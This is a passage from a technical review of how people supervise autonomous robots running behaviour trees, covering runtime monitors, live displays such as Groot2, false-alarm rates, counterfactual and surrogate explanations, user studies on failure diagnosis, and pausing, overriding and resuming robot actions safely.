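A time limit solves the problem. The rule "Whenever the robot enters aisle 4, it leaves within three minutes" fails at a definite moment, so a monitor can report the failure. But someone has to choose a limit long enough to avoid alarms while a colleague finishes unloading, and short enough that the fire exit doesn't stay blocked. Serbinowska and colleagues explain that designers can express time limits in BehaVerify with a blackboard variable that counts ticks. If the tree hangs, however, the counter stops too, so an important limit needs a clock outside the tree.

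Another approach is to monitor for a sign that the system is stuck. The 2024 work on contingency monitors began with a simulated drone flying between known obstacles. The controller had been verified only for a drone that moves at most one square at a time, which meant flying slowly. When the drone flew faster, it broke both its safety rule and its progress rule. For example, it could fly two squares down, two up and two down again without ever reaching its destination.

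The developers added two monitors. One reports a violation if the next move would hit an obstacle, and the other if the drone is about to turn back the way it came. The tree reads both verdicts and responds to either violation by moving one square instead of two, which takes the drone out of the loop. Unlike a tree that a separate program watches, a behaviour tree with monitors includes the monitor's state in the model and can act on the verdict before making the move. But a progress monitor that the researchers generated with NASA's Copilot tool reported each violation one step late, when the drone would already have turned back.

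Because the monitors are part of the model, a model checker can test whether the tree's response to them works. It confirmed that the drone with monitors avoids obstacles, and found a crash when the researchers removed the safety monitor. Proving that the drone makes progress was much harder. The easiest grid, nine squares by nine, took about 25 minutes, and the researchers did not complete the others. The progress monitor also detects only reversals of direction, so it would miss a drone that circled a block of four squares.

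### Live displays of a running tree

Unlike a monitor, which reports on rules that someone has written, a live display shows what the tree is doing, and the supervisor judges whether it is right. The best-known live display for behaviour trees is Groot2, the current version of the graphical editor for BehaviorTree.CPP.

In the source code of ROS's *groot2_publisher.cpp*, the robot's program sends the tree's structure and then, in response to each request from Groot2, the latest status of every node, which is enough for the display to mark the active branch. The program also keeps the previous status of a node that has gone idle, which distinguishes an action that finished from one that the tree interrupted. At tick 75 of the pick-and-place run, the recharge branch would be running and the drive to the place station would be idle, with running as its previous status, so a supervisor could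 work out that the robot had interrupted a delivery.

The status data leave out several things a supervisor might need:

- They have no times. A supervisor cannot tell from a condition's last result whether the tree tested it on this tick or a minute ago, which is the information that would have exposed the drone's skipped battery test.
- They contain no history. A node that fails and recovers between two requests leaves no trace. The program can record changes of status, but only after someone starts a recording, and it holds at most 1,000 changes that Groot2 has not yet collected before discarding the oldest. At ten changes a second, that is 100 seconds.
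- They do not explain results. Groot2 can request blackboard values, but, as ROS's *t11_groot_howto.cpp* shows, it displays a custom data type such as a position only if the developer has registered it.

Developers can also save every change to a file, as that example does, which matters if someone will review a night's work in the morning. According to ROS, the live viewer for py_trees has a blackboard view and a rewindable timeline, which would suit a supervisor who had briefly looked away. But Ghzouli and colleagues describe it as not well maintained.

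How much a display reveals depends on how finely the designers divided the tree. If "plan a path" and "follow the path" are separate nodes, the supervisor can see which failed. If a single "move" action contains both, the display shows only that the move failed. But more nodes make a tree harder to understand, and there is no accepted compromise. In Ghzouli and colleagues' survey, 84 per cent of answers described choosing the level of detail as challenging, and respondents split almost evenly between high, moderate and low detail.

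A display can also be out of date without appearing so. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes an operator panel that shows the current action and figures on whether the panel and robot are exchanging data correctly. The panel counts the nodes in the operator's copy of the tree and in the robot's separately, so a mismatch is visible. Supervisors of any remote robot could use this simple safeguard.

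### Agents that direct a supervisor's attention

A live display works only if someone is watching it. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021), in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, designed belief-desire-intention agents that also notify people when something needs attention. They started from Can, a language for such agents. A Can agent drops an intention that it can take no further, whether the intention has succeeded or failed, and afterwards nobody can tell which. The researchers gave each task an identifier and one of four statuses: pending, active, success or failure.

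They also added an estimate of progress, which is the agent's position in its current plan divided by the plan's length. If a request leads to a plan with two actions, the full sequence has four entries (the request, the choice of plan and the two actions), so an agent at the first action is at the third entry, or 75 per cent. If that action fails and the agent switches to a plan with three actions, it is at the second of five entries, or 40 per cent. A supervisor who sees the figure drop knows that something went wrong. The estimate is a poor forecast of time because a two-second take-off counts as much as a twenty-minute flight, and the researchers acknowledge that a realistic estimate would need more information about each action.

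To direct attention, the designers write rules of the form "if the agent believes this, it adopts that task". In their example, a delivery drone with a failed engine lands and parks itself. The belief that it has parked triggers a new task: sending its coordinates to a human teammate. The agent doesn't adopt the task again while working on it, so the drone doesn't send a stream of messages. Using model checking, the researchers confirmed that, in a model with 44 states, the belief always leads to the task.

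The guarantee concerns the agent, and the study did not test whether people respond well to the messages. Designers must also decide in advance which beliefs matter. In the example, a rule notifies the teammate after the drone has parked, but no rule does so when the engine fails. Adding one would be easy, but each additional rule is another source of interruptions.

### How many alerts are real

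Interruptions add up quickly when faults are rare. Suppose a fault is present in one check out of every 1,000. The monitor detects 95 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, of which it detects 95. The other 99,900 checks produce 1,998 false alarms. The share of alerts that are real is therefore

95 / (95 + 1,998) = 4.5 per cent,

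or about one in 22. In general, if p is the proportion of checks with a fault, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). When p is very small, f matters far more than d. Even perfect detection would raise the share only to 4.8 per cent.

At one check a minute, a supervisor on an eight-hour shift would get about ten alerts, with a real one roughly every two shifts. People who learn that nearly every alert is false have good reason to stop investigating them, and the monitor's 95 per cent detection rate would then be of little use.

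Designers can raise the share of alerts that are genuine by making the monitor harder to trigger. The table compares the original monitor with two alternatives, again for 100,000 checks. The first uses a hypothetical stricter threshold that lowers detection to 80 per cent and false alarms to 0.1 per cent. The second alerts only after two positive checks in a row.

| Setting | Faults detected (of 100) | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
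|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Stricter threshold | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Two checks in a row | 90 | 40 | 69% |

Requiring two checks looks like the best option on these figures, which assume that faults last long enough for both checks and that errors are independent. Errors may not be independent, because a dirty camera lens can cause the same false alarm on every check. The right threshold also depends on how serious a missed fault is. Missing 20 faults in 100 may be tolerable for late pallets but unacceptable for blocked fire exits, so a single threshold for all rules is probably a mistake.

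Grouping related alerts reduces the number of interruptions without discarding detections. If a dirty lens causes forty alerts, the supervisor needs only one message about the lens. A behaviour model makes grouping easier because the software can combine alerts from the same rule or branch. However, a real fault could join a group the supervisor has already dismissed, so a new kind of alert, or a more serious one, should open a new group.

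Recent deployments show that a monitor's usefulness depends heavily on how often faults occur. *RoboMonitor* (2026) tested a learned monitor on a real robot that packs reels. Over 40 trials, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them without help. The monitor triggered no unnecessary recoveries. This is a good result, but failures were common in these trials, and a monitor that wrongly interrupted 7 per cent of trials would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no such error in 40 trials.

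*Harness Robotic OS* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that inspects a residential area for hazards, including blocked fire passages. It reports that false positives and missed hazards were both below 5 per cent, and that 99 per cent of alarms reached their destination. It also reports detection rates of 85 to 95 per cent for particular hazards, which seems inconsistent with so few misses unless the figures measure different things. If both error rates were 5 per cent, about two alarms in three would be real when one check in ten involved a hazard, but only about one in 50 when one check in 1,000 did.

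Fast monitors need even lower false-alarm rates. *SENTIL* (2026) ran on a small computer in an autonomous vehicle during two hours of real driving. It evaluated 60 rules 85 times a second and finished all 612,000 rounds on time. The test measured speed, not the accuracy of the alerts. At 85 checks a second, a 2 per cent false-alarm rate on one rule would produce 1.7 false alarms a second.

### When the log or the assumptions are wrong

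When a monitor compares a log with a formula, its mistakes come from its input, because the comparison itself adds no statistical error. If the drone's battery gauge sticks at "low", the monitor never receives a critical reading, so the five-tick deadline never starts. The monitor then reports no violation while the battery runs flat.

The drone's tree had a related fault. It stopped measuring the battery during the flight to the charging station. A monitor that took its readings from the tree's blackboard would also have missed the critical battery level, for the same reason. The monitor would need its own connection to the battery, or a rule that a fresh reading must arrive every few ticks.

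Missing events can cause both false alarms and missed violations. If the log is missing the entry for a landing, the monitor reports a violation even though the drone is safely on the ground. A missing critical reading can leave a real violation unreported while the drone is still in the air. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) proposes extra verdicts for monitors that receive only some events. One of them means that it is unknown so far whether the rule holds, and that the monitor will never be able to report a violation. An engineer who got this verdict during testing would know that the robot needed another sensor or log entry.

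The surroundings may also differ from what the model assumes. Engineers can often write an assumption as a rule and monitor it, for example by checking that the simulated drone has moved at most one square since the last tick. An alert means the earlier proof no longer applies, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Engineers cannot do this for a requirement that nobody thought of. A monitor for the warehouse robot's own rules would have reported no violation on the night it blocked the fire exit. A general rule against standing still for more than three minutes anywhere except the charger and the loading dock would have raised an alert, even though it doesn't mention fire exits.

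## Explaining decisions from the model

When an alert shows that the warehouse robot has stood still for three minutes, the supervisor knows to check on it but not why it stopped. If the robot runs on a behaviour model, software can read the model and answer questions in words. Some answers need only the names of the nodes and their places in the tree. Others need a record of past values and a way to calculate what would have happened if one of those values had been different.

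### Answers from the tree's hierarchy

Han, Giger and colleagues (2021), in *Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees*, wrote algorithms that answer a fixed set of questions from a behaviour tree. Their main example is a wheeled robot with one arm that collects screws, gears and casing parts for a gearbox kit. At one point it has to insert a large gear into the chuck, or clamp, of a machine that cuts threads. In simplified form, that part of the tree looks like this:

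```
build a gearbox kit
`-- Subtree: go insert large gear
    |-- Retry
    |   `-- move to see chuck
    `-- Retry
        `-- Sequence (no name)
            |-- Sequence: detect chuck
            |   |-- lift torso
            |   |-- look at chuck roughly
            |   `-- detect chuck
            `-- Selector: insert large gear
                |-- Sequence: insert large gear
                |   |-- convert to insertion pose
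                |   |-- look at chuck
                |   `-- ...
                `-- retreat arm
```

The software keeps track of which node is running. Han and colleagues also let conditions return "running", because a check that takes no time in a computer game can take a while on a real robot. Suppose someone asks questions while the robot is carrying out "look at chuck roughly":

| Question | Nodes consulted | Answer |
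|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | The running node | "I look at chuck roughly." |
| Why are you doing this? | Its ancestors, going up to the first that has a different name and is not a decorator | "I look at chuck roughly in order to detect chuck." |
| What is your subgoal? | The nearest subtree above it | "My subgoal is to go insert large gear." |
| What is your goal? | The root | "My overall goal is to build a gearbox kit." |
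| How do you achieve your subgoal? | The descendants of the subtree, going down each branch to the first suitable name | Move to see the chuck, detect it, insert the gear |

To explain a failure, the software climbs the tree from the running node, looking for a selector whose first child has failed or a retry node that has begun another attempt. It then searches downwards for the leaf that failed. If "look at chuck" has failed and the robot is retreating its arm, the answer is "I could not insert large gear because look at chuck failed." The climb stops at the current subtree, so once the robot has moved on to picking screws, the answer would not mention the gear.

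The second domain is a simulated taxi that must deliver a passenger while paying as little as possible in tolls. An optimisation program computed the route, and the researchers converted it semi-automatically into a tree. When the taxi moves right, the algorithm reasonably explains that it is navigating to the passenger. When the taxi reaches the destination, the explanation is "I drop off passenger in order to go drop off passenger." The algorithm requires only that the two names in an explanation differ as text, so the quality of its explanations depends on how people named the nodes.

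These "why" answers give the purpose of an action but not what triggered it. At tick 75 of the pick-and-place run, the algorithm's answer would be that the robot is moving to the charger to recharge. A supervisor could guess that, and would probably rather know that the battery is at 29 per cent.

When a tree reacts to events, the question "What next?" has no single answer. At tick 60, the robot is carrying the object to the place station. It will place the object if the drive succeeds, but if the drive fails, the whole tree fails because the selector has no other branch to try. If the battery drops below 30 per cent on the way, the robot will turn towards the charger. Software can work out these outcomes from the tick rules, but every condition further to the left adds another possible interruption, so a complete answer for a large tree would be too long to use. A display could show the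 expected next step and the one or two interruptions closest to happening.

### How counterfactual explanations work

People who ask why a robot did something often have an alternative in mind, such as carrying on with the delivery. A counterfactual explanation names something that, had it been different, would have led to that alternative. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) presents a method for generating such explanations automatically.

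While the robot works, the software records every change in its variables and the result of every node it runs. It also builds a causal model of one tick. In this model, each node i has a variable Eᵢ for whether it ran and rᵢ for what it returned, and each action also has dᵢ for the option it chose. The rules for ticks determine many of the links between these variables. For example, a leftmost child runs whenever its parent does.

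Engineers have to list which variables each leaf reads and changes, which options each action can choose from, and how the variables affect one another. Because a variable can change during a tick, the model keeps a separate copy of it for each stage, much as BehaVerify does when it compresses a tick.

A question has the form why(A, B), where A is what happened and B is the alternative. The software first restores the values recorded when A happened and excludes every variable that could not have influenced A. It then changes the remaining variables one at a time, recalculates the tick and keeps each change that produces B. If no single change works, it tries pairs, then larger combinations up to a set limit.

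This can be done by hand for the pick-and-place robot at tick 75, when the supervisor asks why it is not carrying on with the delivery. Let E_P stand for whether the pick-and-place branch runs. The question is why(E_P = false, E_P = true). The battery condition has returned success, the drive to the charger is running and so the recharge branch returns "running". The selector runs the pick-and-place branch only if the recharge branch returns failure. The main changes to try are:

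| Change | Recharge branch returns | Does the pick-and-place branch run? |
|---|---|---|
| Battery at 30% or more | failure | yes |
| Battery condition returns failure | failure | yes |
| Route to charger blocked | failure | yes |
| Drive to charger returns failure | failure | yes |
| Drive to charger returns success | running, as charging starts | no |
| Recharge branch returns failure | failure | yes |
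| Recharge branch returns success | success | no |

The first row gives the explanation the supervisor probably wanted. The robot is not delivering because its battery is below 30 per cent, and it would deliver if the battery were at 30 per cent or more. The third row shows the design fault described earlier. If something blocked the route to the charger, the robot would go back to carrying objects on a low battery.

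The supervisor can then ask why the battery was below 30 per cent. A variable's value at the start of one tick is its last value in the tick before, so the search can continue backwards through the record. How far back it can go depends on what the engineers included in the model. For example, if they left out that driving uses up charge, the search stops at the battery reading.

Tick 75 is a convenient choice because the recharge sequence starts from the beginning. On the next tick, the sequence resumes at the drive because it has memory, so the battery condition does not run. The rule that a leftmost child runs whenever its parent does would then be wrong, and a causal model for this tree would need another rule for memory.

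### What the evaluation found

To test the method, Love and colleagues ran a tree twice with one starting value changed, found the first point where the two runs differed, and used the method to explain the difference. The method passed if the changed value was among its explanations. They made 1,800 such comparisons using 450 random combinations of trees and variables. The change affected behaviour in 706 of them, and the method passed every time.

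Another test used a more realistic task, in which a social robot leads a simulated person through a memory exercise. The tree had 33 nodes and the situation had 26 variables, which produced a causal model with 177 nodes and 406 links. Changing the person's attributes, such as attention or memory, altered the robot's behaviour in 196 of 200 comparisons, and the method again passed in all 196.

These perfect scores are good evidence that the search works, but weaker evidence that it would work on real robots, because the causal model contained the same rules as the simulation. If engineers forget to model an action's effect on a variable, the method misses every explanation that depends on that link, and nothing in the answer shows the omission. The method also assumes that the same values always lead to the same behaviour, which is seldom true of a gripper or a camera. It does not yet cover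 parallel nodes or decorators, so it cannot handle the retry node in the pick-and-place tree.

A supervisor would also have trouble with the number of explanations, which averaged 8.5 per question in the memory exercise and went as high as 38. In the hand-worked example, five changes answer the question, but three only restate a result further along the same chain. Love and colleagues suggest filtering out implausible changes. Questions and answers are still in formal notation, and the researchers have not tested the explanations on people.

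### Reasons that are missing from the tree

An explanation drawn from a tree can accurately describe the tree's decision and still be wrong about the world. Han and colleagues describe how sensor noise can make two gearbox parts look similar in height, so the robot picks up the wrong one. If every node then returns success, their algorithm outputs "Nothing went wrong." A counterfactual search has the same weakness because it uses recorded values. If the battery is full but its gauge is stuck at 29 per cent, the search will correctly identify that reading as the reason the robot went to the charger. Wording such as "the gauge read 29 per cent" would at least remind the supervisor that the gauge could be wrong.

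Designers' reasons are usually missing from the model too. The taxi takes three extra steps to avoid one toll, and a passenger might reasonably think the toll was the better choice. Han and colleagues propose showing the taxi's route next to the one the person expected and highlighting the differences. This shows where the routes differ, but not why. The taxi avoids the toll because the optimisation program that produced its route was given a higher cost for a toll than for three steps, and that cost does not appear in the tree.

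Similarly, the search at tick 75 changes values but not the tree, so it cannot explain why the threshold is 30 per cent or why recharging has priority over delivery. Designers would have to write down such reasons, perhaps as notes on the nodes, as the assessors of the gantry robot did with hazards. For the warehouse robot in aisle 4, a correct explanation would be that a person is within two metres. It would not mention the fire exit, because no rule refers to it.

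### Explanations from a surrogate model

Some manufacturers do not let outsiders read their robots' behaviour models, and some robots have none. In either case, engineers can fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the robot's observed behaviour, and explain the surrogate instead. The surrogate only describes the robot, which keeps running on its original software. A later section covers a different method, extracting a readable model from a neural network to replace the network.

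Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023), in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, explained the decisions of uncrewed boats that survey a stretch of river. They recorded ten simulated missions, which gave 5,056 examples. Each example paired five facts about the boat's situation, such as its current objective and whether it had found an obstacle, with one of six behaviours. They trained a decision tree with at most 15 leaves to predict the behaviour from these facts, and turned the facts that contributed most to each prediction into a sentence.

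The surrogate predicted about 90 per cent of behaviours correctly in simulation and 99 per cent of 1,331 examples in a trial with real boats on the Charles River in Boston. The trial left out one of the behaviours that the surrogate had confused with others in simulation, so the higher score does not show that real behaviour was easier to predict. In one simulated mission, the surrogate produced a false explanation after the boat had begun its survey. The researchers suspect that the boat's software uses an internal variable that they had not recorded.

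Even the 99 per cent measures only whether the surrogate predicted the right behaviour, and a surrogate can do that for the wrong reason. Suppose the warehouse robot's battery happened to run low at two every morning during the recordings. A surrogate that had learned "at two o'clock, drive to the charger" would predict those nights perfectly, but it would mislead the supervisor on the first night the robot started with a half-empty battery. The reasons can also be uncertain. In the boats' surrogate, the decision tree had used three facts for the false explanation, but a standard method for measuring each fact's contribution assigned a contribution to only one.

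Explanations from the robot's own model avoid this guesswork, but they depend on engineers describing each skill's inputs and effects correctly. When the model is available, it is the better source for explaining which rule applied. A surrogate is useful for closed systems if the interface presents the surrogate's reasons as estimates and engineers retrain it whenever the robot's software changes.

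Researchers working on driverless vehicles also look for causes by simulating what would have happened in a different situation. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, give a language model the results of such simulations and have it write the explanation. They tested their system, AXIS, with five language models in ten driving scenarios. Compared with other methods, AXIS raised the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7 per cent for every model and improved predictions of vehicles' goals by 23 per cent for four of the five, but predictions of the vehicles' next actions were about as accurate as before. However, another language model judged the explanations and made the predictions, so these results do not show that a human supervisor would benefit.

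### Whether explanations help people find faults

Many user studies measure whether people like or trust a robot more when it explains itself. *REX* (2024), for example, tested a robot that repairs its own failures and explains what it did, and the study's quantitative measures were trust and satisfaction. A supervisor needs explanations that help them find what is wrong, and trust scores do not measure whether an explanation does this.

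LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, measured both. They showed 186 people videos of the gearbox robot failing to put a screw in a tray, and asked them to pick the cause from a list. Each person saw three failures, each with a different kind of message. One message said only that the robot could not complete its task. Another, modelled on Han and colleagues' method, named the subgoal and the action that had failed, as in "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw". For the remaining message, the researchers had added nodes to the tree that check assumptions, such as whether the tray is within reach. It named the violated assumption, often before the robot had tried the action. The table shows the share of people who chose the right cause:

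| Failure | No explanation | Failed action | Violated assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Screw bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Tray out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

Naming the failed action helped little, and with the empty bin it led people to a particular mistake. After hearing that the robot could not detect a screw, 52 per cent concluded that the bin held screws the robot had failed to see, compared with 5 per cent of those who got no explanation. The message was true but left out the cause, so people guessed it. In the warehouse, a supervisor who made that mistake might clean the camera when the robot needed more screws.

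People still trusted the robot more when it named the failed action than when it gave no explanation, with average ratings of 4.1 and 3.7 on a seven-point scale. They were also more confident in their diagnoses, at 5.7 against 5.2. But when the bin had moved, their answers did not differ significantly from those of people who heard no explanation. A designer who looked only at the ratings would have thought this kind of explanation worked well.

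The large gains from naming the violated assumption should be interpreted cautiously. The message that named it contained more information, but it also came earlier and nearly gave away the right answer on the list. The researchers also inserted the checks by hand and staged the failures, whereas real faults may violate assumptions that nobody thought to check. Still, the result suggests that adding conditions to a tree can improve its explanations more than rewording the answers does.

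An earlier experiment suggests the same conclusion. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) had 70 people without robotics expertise diagnose failures of a simulated kitchen robot and choose a fix. Participants judged six failures without help, then twelve more with either no explanation or one of four kinds, and the researchers measured how much each group improved. The simplest explanations named only the failed action, such as "Robot could not find the object." Others added context, such as "because the object is hidden from view," and some also mentioned the last step the robot had completed.

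Explanations with context improved people's diagnoses significantly more than those without it, and helped people choose a fix significantly better than no explanation did. Mentioning history, meaning the last completed step, also helped compared with no explanation. Combining context and history worked best overall and was especially useful for faults inside the robot that nobody could see. Behaviour trees can supply the history easily because the software records which nodes have succeeded, but the context has to come from a condition or a sensor.

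In a second study with 41 people, Das and colleagues used a neural network to write explanations for failures in an office it had not been trained on. Participants who received these explanations diagnosed faults about as well as those who received explanations written by hand. With only 12 to 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers had also trained ten versions of the network and chosen the one that performed best on the same office failures, so the explanations may have been better than the network would produce in a new building. On average, the ten versions produced the correct explanation 82 per cent of the time.

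In both experiments, people knew that something had failed and had time to think about it. Neither tested whether explanations help a supervisor notice a fault or predict what the robot will do next. The benefit may also depend on how people work with the robot. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, found in simulations that the effects of explanations varied with how much the person and the machine relied on each other. In morally sensitive situations, people also seemed to take more responsibility for decisions when the machine explained the possible consequences. For the warehouse supervisor, such an explanation would mention the blocked exit as well as the person in the aisle.

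## Pausing, overriding and editing behaviour

When the robot has stopped in front of a fire exit, the warehouse supervisor needs to move it, and a stop button cannot do that. People can intervene in a running robot in about six ways: they can stop it, pause it, supply information, choose among options, take manual control or edit its behaviour model. The table shows how each affects the pick-and-place robot's behaviour tree while the robot is carrying an object to the place station.

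| Intervention | Action halted | What must be safe | Memory that persists | Where execution resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The drive | Wheels still, gripper closed | Depends on the type of node | Nowhere, until a person restarts the robot |
| Pause | None, if the skill can wait | The robot can hold its position and its load | All of it | Where the drive left off |
| Supply information | None, unless a condition changes | The new value is correct | All of it, apart from the new value | At the next tick |
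| Choose among options | The option that was running, if any | The robot can wait for an answer | All of it | In the chosen branch |
| Take manual control | The drive | Only one source of commands | Stored positions, which may be out of date | At the stored step or the first one, depending on the library |
| Edit the model | Everything | The robot is at rest | None that is reliable, since stored positions refer to the old tree | At the root of the new tree |

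The European machinery regulation does not let a remote supervisor edit the model, so changing a rule would be somebody else's job.

### What happens when a tree halts an action

A behaviour tree can send an action a halt signal, but the skill has to stop the robot safely. *On the Implementation of Behavior Trees in Robotics* gives the example of a two-legged robot, which must put both feet on the ground before it abandons a walk. In the same paper, a robot that fetches bottles moves its arm back to the home position when halted, but only if it isn't holding anything. Supervisors should therefore know that a robot may keep moving after it receives a halt signal.

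In some libraries, an action does a small piece of work at each tick. It stops when the ticks stop, so the designer has to make sure the robot is stable after each piece. In other libraries, the action runs separately and the tree only checks whether it has finished. This is easier to program, but a faulty halting routine could leave the wheels turning after the tree has moved on.

Ghiorzi and colleagues define halting as an operation that blocks the whole tree until it finishes, and they assume it takes less than one tick. Ingrand also expects the halting function to be fast. If the walking robot took two seconds to plant its feet and the tree ticked once a second, the tree would test no conditions during those two seconds. This is a good reason to give an emergency stop its own connection to the motors.

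In Ghiorzi and colleagues' code, a reactive node that switches branches starts the new action before it halts the old one. If the new action passes on a supervisor's joystick commands, the wheels could briefly receive two sets of commands. The researchers would prefer trees to have a built-in safeguard against this.

Pausing needs its own routine. *Improving the Parallel Execution of Behavior Trees* (2018) distinguishes an action the robot no longer needs from one that only has to wait. A walking robot plants both feet if the walk is over, but only slows its motors if it is waiting for another action. Without such a routine, designers might add a high-priority branch that tests whether someone has pressed "pause", but the tree would treat this like any other interruption and halt the driving action. They could instead stop sending ticks, but then the tree would not check for a low battery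 during a long pause.

Interruptions also vary in how much progress they preserve. *Productive Multitasking for Industrial Robots* (2021) describes a range from continuing a task, to putting it on hold, to reversing it. For example, a robot that puts a part down in a nearby bin keeps some of its progress. An emergency stop is different because a person has to act before the robot can do anything else.

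Designers can avoid awkward halfway states by allowing interruptions only at certain times. *A Resourceful Reframing of Behavior Trees* (2018) mentions the use of this approach in computer games. The pick-and-place robot, for example, might finish lowering an object before pausing. The supervisor then has to wait up to the full duration of that action, which may be too long if someone's hand is underneath.

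Supplying information can be as simple as changing a value on the blackboard. If the supervisor enters a new position for the place station, the robot needs to plan a new path, but it doesn't have to halt anything else. But the tree may overwrite the change. For example, if it measures the battery at every tick, the next measurement will replace a battery level the supervisor typed in.

Designers can offer the supervisor a choice through what Ghiorzi and colleagues call a switch node, which reads a number from the blackboard and ticks the child with that number. When the supervisor chooses a different child, the switch halts the old one before starting the new one. If the node that waits for the supervisor's answer returns "running", a reactive tree can keep testing its higher-priority conditions in the meantime. The designer also has to decide what the robot does if nobody answers.

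### An unsafe resumption and its repair

Manual control creates a particular problem because the supervisor can change the robot's situation without changing what its memory nodes have stored. Suppose the pick-and-place robot's tree has a new branch on the far left that hands control to the supervisor on request. The earlier run continues after the robot has recharged:

| Tick | What happens | Step stored by the sequence |
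|---|---|---|
| 3,740 | The robot reaches the place station and starts to extend its arm. | Place object |
| 3,742 | A colleague leans over the station. The supervisor takes manual control, and the arm halts with the gripper closed. | Place object |
| 3,743–3,760 | The supervisor backs the robot away by two metres, and the colleague steps into the gap. | Place object |
| 3,761 | The supervisor hands back control. The robot extends its arm and opens the gripper. | Place object |

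The object falls at the colleague's feet, even though the tree has followed its rules. The halted sequence kept its stored step, whereas a parallel node with memory in Ghiorzi and colleagues' code clears its record when halted. Two memory nodes in the same tree can therefore resume in different ways.

Clearing the sequence's memory would only send the robot back to the pick station with its gripper full. A better repair is to replace the last two steps, "Move to place station" and "Place object", with a small branch that has no memory:

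```
Sequence (memory): pick and place
|-- Move to pick station
|-- Retry up to 3 times
|   `-- Pick object
`-- Sequence (no memory): deliver
    |-- Selector (no memory)
    |   |-- Condition: at place station?
    |   `-- Move to place station
    `-- Place object
```

When the supervisor hands back control, the outer sequence resumes at "deliver". The condition fails because the robot is two metres away, so it drives back to the station before placing the object. The same repair works if a low battery interrupts the placing.

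The location test doesn't cover the case where a colleague has taken the object out of the gripper. The condition "object in gripper?" belongs at the start of the placing skill, where it runs once. If the designer put it next to the location test, the tree would repeat it at every tick. It would then fail as soon as the gripper opened, interrupting the arm while it was still over the station.

Even the repaired robot starts moving when it regains control, and the colleague may still be in the way. A display could show the robot's next action and require the supervisor to confirm it before handing back control.

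### The time budget

An intervention works only if it takes effect before the hazard arrives:

noticing + understanding + deciding + taking effect < time until the hazard

On the night in the warehouse, the robot reaches the colleague in aisle 4 about 30 seconds after it turns off its route. Suppose it travels at 1 metre per second and the supervisor orders it to stop before it enters the aisle. The order might take 0.25 seconds to cross the network and wait up to a second for the next tick. The halting routine might add 0.5 seconds and the braking 1.25, which makes 3 seconds in all. The table compares three arrangements, with invented but plausible figures in seconds:

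| | Floor map only | Alert that gives the reason | The same alert, and the robot halves its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Understanding | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Deciding | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Taking effect | 3 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Total | 35 | 17 | 16.4 |
| Time until the hazard | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Margin | −5 | 13 | 43.6 |

The figures for the alert are based on the supervisor turning from the paperwork to the robot almost at once. If noticing and understanding took 27 seconds, the figure from research on automated driving, the total with the alert would be 35 seconds and the supervisor would be too late again. With the slower robot, the total would be 34.4 seconds, which still leaves a margin of more than 25 seconds. Slowing the robot when something unusual happens is therefore more dependable than improving the message, although it delays the work whenever the alert is false.

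### When to intervene, and who should decide

Intervening early leaves more time, but the intervention isn't necessarily a good one. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2025) asked 27 people (11 novices, 11 with intermediate experience and 5 experts) to supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. They could intervene once in each tunnel, by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. Everyone saw the same recording until they intervened, and the researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much the robot explored.

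Novices intervened earlier than intermediates and experts, and their timing varied less, perhaps because they reacted to obvious signs such as a robot that had stopped. Experts gave the robot more time to free itself, were more consistent in where they placed the waypoint, and tended to point the robot away from the trouble. Robots explored significantly more with help from experts or intermediates than with help from novices or no help. Help from novices made no significant difference. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help.

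Novices were nonetheless about as confident as experts, with average ratings of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10. Intermediates, whose help was much more useful than the novices', averaged only 4.2. Only 19 people answered this question, and five experts are too few to represent experts in general. The analysis also seems to treat each person's four runs as four different people's, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

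Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help, but asking too often creates the problem of false alerts described earlier. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) used records of simulated exploration to teach a robot when to ask. The software learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after a person helped. The robot asked mostly when it was likely to make little progress alone, and more often when help looked useful.

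Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors while also checking pictures of objects it had found. Each completed three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with the learned alerts and one with alerts based on fixed thresholds. The fixed thresholds triggered an alert if the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new in 10 seconds.

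| | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and then progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Seconds from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned alerts led to more exploration with fewer interruptions and a lower workload. The differences in recovery time and trust were not significant. Recovery times varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 10 seconds for the learned alerts, so designers who plan around the average would often allow too little time.

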